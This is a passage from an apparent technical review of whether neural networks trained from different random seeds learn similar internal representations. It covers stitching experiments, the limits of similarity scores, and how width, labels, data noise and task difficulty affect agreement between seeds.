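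We can't determine by training a map on the labels whether two seeds of one CIFAR-10 network rely on different information. Bansal and colleagues showed that a network trained from one seed can use features from the other, which is a weaker claim than that both networks have learned the same features.

### Fitting the map to activations instead

The alternative is to fit the map by least squares, as when computing explained variance, and then measure accuracy. In ResNet-20, Csiszárik and colleagues lost much more accuracy this way than with task-trained maps. This has two possible explanations. Least squares may fit high-variance directions that B ignores, like brightness in the opening example, at the expense of directions that B uses. Or training on the task loss may find a map that gets correct outputs from B's later layers without reproducing B's features.

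Further experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues support the first explanation. When they trained the least-squares map further to reproduce B's outputs, accuracy improved while *R²* between the mapped activations and B's own activations fell. *R²* had to fall because the least-squares map maximizes it, but the improvement shows that the map that best predicts B's activations does not give the highest accuracy. They also restricted both maps to 4, 8 or 16 directions. The map trained on B's outputs performed better each time, so the directions with the most variance were not the most useful ones. Accuracy also held up better with training on B's outputs when they used sparse maps, which Li and colleagues had used to find small groups of matching units.

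Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provide evidence for the second explanation in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and stitched every block to every other, both within a network and between networks. This let them repeat Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test and add an easier one, in which a block should be rated most similar to itself. A random guess among the eight blocks would be right 12.5% of the time.

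| Measure | Finds the same block within a network | Finds the corresponding block in another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Stitched accuracy, map trained on task loss | 64% | 35% |
| Stitched accuracy, least-squares map | 100% | 66% |
| Size of the least-squares error | 100% | 93% |
| Centred kernel alignment | 100% | 96% |

With the task-trained map, a block often came out as more similar to some other block than to itself.

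The third row uses nearly the same quantity as explained variance, and its 93% is far better than the 45% that Kornblith and colleagues found for linear regression. One likely reason is that the 1×1 map compares features at the same position, so it has far fewer parameters than a regression on the whole flattened layer. If so, regression did poorly partly because of how they fitted it.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to tell B's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors flagged most activations from task-trained maps as abnormal, even when the maps connected corresponding blocks near the output of two networks trained from different seeds. B still classified correctly from these activations. When least-squares maps gave high accuracy, the activations also looked normal. High accuracy with a least-squares map is therefore better evidence that two seeds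 share features than high accuracy with a task-trained map.

This evidence is not conclusive, however. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) replied to Smith and colleagues with a test that includes least-squares maps. They stitched four ResNet-18 networks to the same CIFAR-10 network: an exact copy, one trained from a second seed, one first trained without labels, and one that relied on coloured pixels added to reveal the class. In deep layers, ordinary stitching gave high agreement for all four, however the map was fitted. This may be because late activations cluster by class, which would let least squares align two layers that share little except the label.

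To address this, they test whether the two networks are insensitive to the same differences between images. For every training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until network A's activations are almost the same as for the real image. They fit the linear map from A's activations to B's on these synthetic images, then test it on real ones. If B is insensitive to the same differences as A, it responds to each synthetic image almost as it would to the real one, and the map also works on real images. If B responds to differences that A doesn't, the map is fitted to the wrong targets.

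Under this test, agreement dropped least sharply for the exact copy, followed by the second seed, the network that first learned without labels, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. Agreement with this last network quickly fell to chance. So two seeds differ somewhat in what they ignore, but less than networks with different training. The test is demanding because its synthetic images are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding which test is right.

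A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the networks may be incompatible or training may have failed to find a map that works. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training the map from random starting values sometimes got stuck, whereas starting from the least-squares map worked consistently well.

### Do similarity scores predict differences in behaviour?

Two networks trained from different seeds can have equal accuracy on ordinary test images but differ noticeably on corrupted ones. If a similarity score captures something important, networks with less similar activations should also behave less alike. To check this, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*) trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The networks' accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise ranged from roughly 23% to 40%.

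For each of 19 types of image corruption, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate network as the reference. They ranked the other networks by how much their activations on ordinary test images differed from the reference's, and again by how much their accuracy on the corrupted images differed. Then they correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the networks with the least similar activations always had the largest gaps in accuracy. Averaged over layers and corruptions, the correlation was 0.06 for distance after the best rotation and 0.04 for centred kernel alignment.

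These scores were therefore almost no help in predicting which seeds would perform differently on corrupted inputs. Ding and colleagues did not test explained variance, but it would probably do little better, because rotations fit convolutional networks from different seeds almost as well as general linear maps do.

The scores predicted accuracy better in one experiment with language models. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that shared their initial training and differed only in the seed for a second stage. On a test designed to expose a faulty shortcut, accuracy varied from 0% to nearly 60%, and the rank correlations were 0.46 to 0.57. When the seed for the initial training also varied, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.24 on two other tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on those tests may have been harder to predict because it varied less.

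The gap in accuracy is a crude measure of how differently two networks behave, though. If each labels 30% of the noisy images correctly, the gap is zero, even if they never get the same image right. Comparing their answers image by image might give a measure that correlates better with the similarity of their activations.

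## What raises and lowers the agreement between seeds

How well two seeds agree depends on the networks' width, the labels they learn from, how they are trained and how much data they have. Task difficulty may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Most experiments on these factors used measures other than explained variance, so their results apply to explained variance only to the extent that it behaves like those measures.

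### Width

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The standard version had 11 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters each. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by one of 13 factors between 0.25 and 7.

They measured agreement with projection-weighted CCA. Many of the directions that ordinary CCA weights equally keep changing after a network's accuracy has levelled off, and Morcos and colleagues regard them as noise. They therefore weight each direction by how much of the first network's activity it accounts for:

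*ρ_PW = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ*, with *αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|*.

Here *ρᵢ* is the *i*-th canonical correlation, *hᵢ* holds the values of that direction across the images, scaled to length one, and *xⱼ* holds the activations of unit *j*. Explained variance has the same form, but with both the correlations and the dot products squared. Suppose the first network has two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1, and the second network shares only the unit with variance 9. Ordinary CCA then gives 0.5, projection weighting gives 0.75, and explained variance gives 0.9.

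Wider networks agreed much more. The final layer has 128 filters in the narrowest network and 3,584 in the widest, but Morcos and colleagues always compared 128 filters, chosen at random, so the higher agreement did not come from comparing more units.

Two proposed mechanisms might explain why larger networks agree more across seeds. One is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. Two large networks are then more likely to contain the same lucky subnetwork. The other comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which each unit is a random draw from one fixed distribution of functions. If two layers contain enough draws, they span nearly the same space. That argument relies on comparing more and more units, so it doesn't easily explain a trend among samples of 128 units.

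Wider networks were also more accurate. Across pairs, test accuracy and CCA distance (1 − *ρ_PW*) correlated at −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without a validation set. But width affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that the distance would predict accuracy among networks of the same width.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with centred kernel alignment and ten networks per width. Alignment approached 1 as the layers widened, and it levelled off at fewer filters in early layers than in later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. Narrow networks therefore seem to share some features that the widest network lacks. If they were only noisier copies of a wide network, they should be more similar to it than to each other. For example, if independent noise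 lowers the correlation between two narrow networks to 0.64, each should still have a correlation of 0.8 with a noise-free copy.

With the usual scaling of weights, making a network very wide can also make its learning "lazy", meaning that its hidden features hardly move from their random starting point. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from that of width itself in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and feed their hidden activity back into themselves. The researchers scaled the weights and learning rate so that the strength of feature learning stayed roughly constant as width increased. Wider networks then had more similar weights and dynamics across seeds, where dynamics means the rule by which hidden activity changes from one step to the next.

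With the usual scaling, the trend was mostly the same. The exception was a memory task where feature learning collapsed in the widest networks and their dynamics became less alike. Neither study of image classifiers controlled for feature learning.

### Real and random labels

Morcos and colleagues also trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on randomly shuffled labels, with the same shuffle for all five. Both groups reached almost zero training loss, but the second group had to memorise the labels, because nothing in an image predicts a random label.

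In the early layers, networks trained on the true labels agreed with each other as well as the memorising networks did. In later layers, the networks trained on the true labels agreed substantially more, although the distances between them were still well above zero. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on the true labels, even though both had learned the same label for each image.

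Within each group, the networks' outputs agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images only the networks trained on true labels agreed this closely. The hidden layers were compared on training images, so the memorising networks had rather different features even on images where their outputs were nearly identical.

The experiment is clean because the images, architecture and number of classes were the same for both groups. However, it doesn't show how much of the extra agreement comes from the class labels. A network that generalises may begin to separate the classes several layers before the output, while one that memorises may separate them only at the end. The label would then account for more of the activity in those layers of the network that generalises.

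The early layers seem to depend little on the choice of labels. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones. Both were much less similar to untrained networks, so the shared early features come from training. (Kapoor and colleagues found high early agreement even before training, but they were comparing untrained networks with each other.)

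### Learning rate and regularisation

In a third experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The eighth layers fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, and one cluster was very different from the other four, even though all the networks had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy. A comparison of seeds should therefore hold the learning rate fixed.

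Penalties on the weights can also increase agreement. Huang and colleagues tried one that favours weight matrices with only a few important directions and another that pushes individual weights to zero. Both made the dynamics and the weights more alike across seeds. The proposed explanation is that a penalty removes features the task does not require, which can differ between seeds. Dropout had a similar effect, up to a point, in experiments by Mehrer and colleagues.

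### The amount of data and its noise

Random labels are the extreme case of noisy data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculated how noise and the number of training examples affect agreement between two networks simple enough to solve exactly. The two networks learn from different examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about agreement between seeds.

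Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers, and a "teacher" produces the correct answer,

*y = w\*·x + ε*.

The teacher's weights *w\** have variance *σ_w²* and the noise *ε* has variance *σ_ε²*, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is *σ_w²/σ_ε²*. A student is a two-layer linear network, *ŷ = W₂W₁x*. Two students start from small weights and train on *n* examples each, drawn separately from the same teacher.

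Small starting weights lead to a hidden layer that varies along essentially one direction, so comparing the students means comparing two lists of *d* input weights. With *α = n/d*, the correlation between the lists is

- *ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))* if *α* > 1,
- *ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α))* if *α* < 1.

Since each hidden layer has one direction, explained variance between them is *ρ²*. The formulas give these values:

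| Examples per input dimension (*α*) | *ρ* at SNR 1 | *ρ* at SNR 5 | Explained variance at SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 96% |

When *α* is above 1, the network is underparameterised, meaning it has more examples than it needs to determine its weights. Each student recovers the teacher's weights plus an error caused by its own noise. As the amount of data grows, this error shrinks and *ρ* approaches 1.

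When *α* is below 1, the network is overparameterised. Its *n* examples cover only *n* of the *d* input directions, and the sets of directions for two students overlap by a fraction *α* on average. Even without noise, *ρ* would therefore be at most *α*.

At *α* = 1, the interpolation threshold, a student has just enough freedom to fit its noisy examples exactly. This requires very large weights that depend on the noise, so agreement falls to zero at any finite SNR.

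If both students had the same examples and differed only in their seeds, *ρ* would be 1 throughout, because training from very small weights leads to one solution per dataset. The linear model therefore explains disagreement caused by different data, but not disagreement between seeds that share their training images. That disagreement must come from something the model leaves out, such as non-linear steps or larger starting weights.

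Umar and Laio then ran simulations with a ReLU network and real images. They measured agreement by how well the nearest neighbours in one network predict closeness in the other, which does not require a linear relation. In a ReLU network with 200 inputs and 20 hidden units, agreement again rose with SNR. It dipped, but not to zero, when the number of examples matched the number of weights.

For CIFAR-10, they trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate sets of up to 25,000 images, with a share of the labels replaced by random ones. More label noise lowered agreement in the penultimate layer, and agreement was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, so the experiment measures the effect of the training data rather than the seed.

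Umar and Laio conclude that agreement does not track generalisation error, the error on new data. In the linear model with *α* above 1, their formula for this error is *σ_ε²·α/(α − 1)*, which does not depend on the signal's strength. Strengthening the signal therefore increases agreement without changing the error. This is partly because the error is measured in absolute terms. As a share of the target's variance, the error at *α* = 2 falls from 100% at SNR 1 to 33% at SNR 5.

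Agreement between seeds can increase while predictions get worse. At SNR 1, going from almost no data to *α* = 0.5 raises *ρ* from 0 to 0.17, but the error also rises, from 100% to 125% of the target's variance, because the students fit noise. The strong correlation between agreement and accuracy that Morcos and colleagues found across widths is therefore not a general rule.

### Do hard tasks force agreement?

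The contravariance principle is that fewer networks can solve a harder task, so any two solutions must be more alike. Cao and Yamins first proposed it informally, and Yamins and Nayebi turned it into theorems.

A task's difficulty is defined separately for each layer, as the smallest number of used units, *m*, with which any network of the given architecture can reach a chosen loss. A used unit is a ReLU unit that switches on for only some inputs and affects the next layer. If two networks agree exactly, up to a linear map, in two successive layers, then at least *m/d* of the units in a layer of *d* units have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task requires 48 used units in a layer of 64, at least 75% of the layer's units must have a counterpart.

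That theorem assumes linear agreement. Another theorem derives it by working backwards from the output. Each class score is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, so it bends where they do. If two networks' scores are linearly related, they must bend in the same places, and the units that cause the bends must match. The argument then repeats for each earlier layer, a process Yamins and Nayebi call zippering.

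Linear algebra alone lets ten class scores fix at most nine directions of hidden activity. Zippering can fix more because it uses the location of every bend, but this requires the scores to agree over a continuous range of inputs and not just on a finite set of images. The theorem also depends on two further assumptions:

- The networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant.
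- The weights avoid an exceptional set where the argument fails. Random weights would fall in this set with probability zero. Trained weights are not random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptions.

Real networks never agree exactly, so they also prove an approximate version. The share of matching units in layer *r* is at least

*1 − e²·ΠL² / ((1 − θ)²d)*,

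where *e* is the mismatch at the final layer, *θ* is how accurate a match must be, and *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow when going back one layer. The product runs over all layers in between.

The guarantee weakens quickly with each layer back from the final one. Suppose all layers are equally wide, every unit has a variance of 1, and a linear map explains 99.99% of the variance at the final layer, so that *e²/d* is 0.0001. With *L* = 2 and *θ* = 0.9, at least 96% of the units match one layer back. Four layers back, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing. The value of *L* here is invented, and Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating real values to future work.

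It is also uncertain whether real networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi think that *m/d* is often moderate or high, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. There is some reason to doubt this for CIFAR-10, since Raghu and colleagues kept only 25 directions of a 512-unit layer and lost almost no accuracy. But a network may need many ReLU units to compute a few directions, so narrowing a layer and retraining would be a better test.

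The theory doesn't explain the effect of width. Widening a layer increases *d* while the task, and so presumably *m*, stays the same. The share of matching units that the theorem guarantees therefore falls, yet measured agreement rises. These findings are compatible because the theorem gives only a lower limit, and the width experiments compared whole layers instead of single units.

### Evidence from recurrent networks

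Yamins and Nayebi cite Huang and colleagues as support. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including remembering the last signal on each of several channels and tracking a position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks with different starting weights in each condition and stopped training each one soon after it reached a fixed loss, so that the networks being compared performed about equally well.

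Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels. This made the networks' dynamics more alike on all four tasks, but their weights less alike. In one task, in which the network compares two pulses separated by a delay, lengthening the delay had the same effect. The longer delay is a better test of the effect of difficulty because it doesn't add outputs that all the networks must learn to produce.

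However, harder tasks also caused more feature learning. When Huang and colleagues increased feature learning directly, without changing the task, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. Difficulty may therefore act mainly by moving networks away from their random starting features rather than by reducing the number of possible solutions.

The study's linear measure, SVCCA, does not clearly support contravariance either, because SVCCA agreement did not change consistently with task difficulty. SVCCA is closer to explained variance than the study's measure of dynamics is. Huang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to SVCCA treating each moment as a separate sample, and expect SVCCA to be more useful for networks without recurrence. Their explanation is reasonable, but Yamins and Nayebi's theorems concern linear agreement, so similar dynamics are only indirect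 evidence for the theorems.

Another experiment shows that a task can permit solutions that are not linearly related. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier ones. The later networks still solved the standard neuroscience tasks but represented the relevant information less linearly. Some even did better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions. Networks trained in the ordinary way may therefore agree across seeds partly because training favours certain solutions, even where the task permits others. A defender of contravariance could reply that these tasks are too easy.

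### Why CIFAR-100 seems to point the other way

Dong and colleagues found lower explained variance between seeds on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and so did Li and Ni when they used the same architecture for both datasets. A loose reading of contravariance predicts the opposite, because CIFAR-100 is harder.

This is consistent with the theorems, which apply to networks that reach the same low loss and whose outputs are linearly related. CIFAR-100 networks make more mistakes and probably differ more in their outputs. Test accuracy also doesn't measure difficulty in the sense of *m*, and explained variance includes directions of activity that the classifier ignores, which a minimal network would have little room for.

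The results are evidence against the loose reading, and so is the experiment with random labels. Memorising 50,000 arbitrary labels probably uses more units than learning the true ones, yet it led to less agreement. This case doesn't contradict the theorems either, since the memorising networks' outputs agreed only on the training images.

The lower agreement on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to a shortage of data, since it has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The linear model of Umar and Laio makes this plausible but can't confirm it, because networks trained from different seeds normally share their training images.

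The gap between the datasets also varies by architecture. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) fitted ten small convolutional networks per dataset to one shared representation, with a separate rotation for each network. The shared representation explained 91% of the variance in the last layer on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. These figures are not directly comparable with explained variance between two networks, because the shared representation draws on all ten, but they suggest that having more classes does not necessarily reduce agreement by much.

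A cleaner test would keep the images fixed and change only the labels. This is easy with CIFAR-100, because every image has a fine label (one of 100) and a coarse label (one of 20).

### What else changed in each experiment

| Cause | Effect on agreement | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Width, image classifiers | higher | test accuracy, probably feature learning |
| Width, recurrent networks | higher | little, as feature learning was roughly constant |
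| Random labels | lower in later layers | ability to generalise, which random labels rule out |
| Label noise, CIFAR-10 | lower | test accuracy; pairs differed in their images, not their seeds |
| Harder task, recurrent networks | higher for dynamics, unclear for SVCCA | feature learning, often the number of outputs |
| CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | mostly lower | images, number of classes, images per class, accuracy |
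| Greater depth | higher, according to Dong and colleagues | width, batch normalisation, number of weights |

The best-controlled results are for random labels, width in recurrent networks, and dropout, but none of them used explained variance. Only the comparisons between datasets and between depths used it or a close equivalent, and in those comparisons several other things changed at once.
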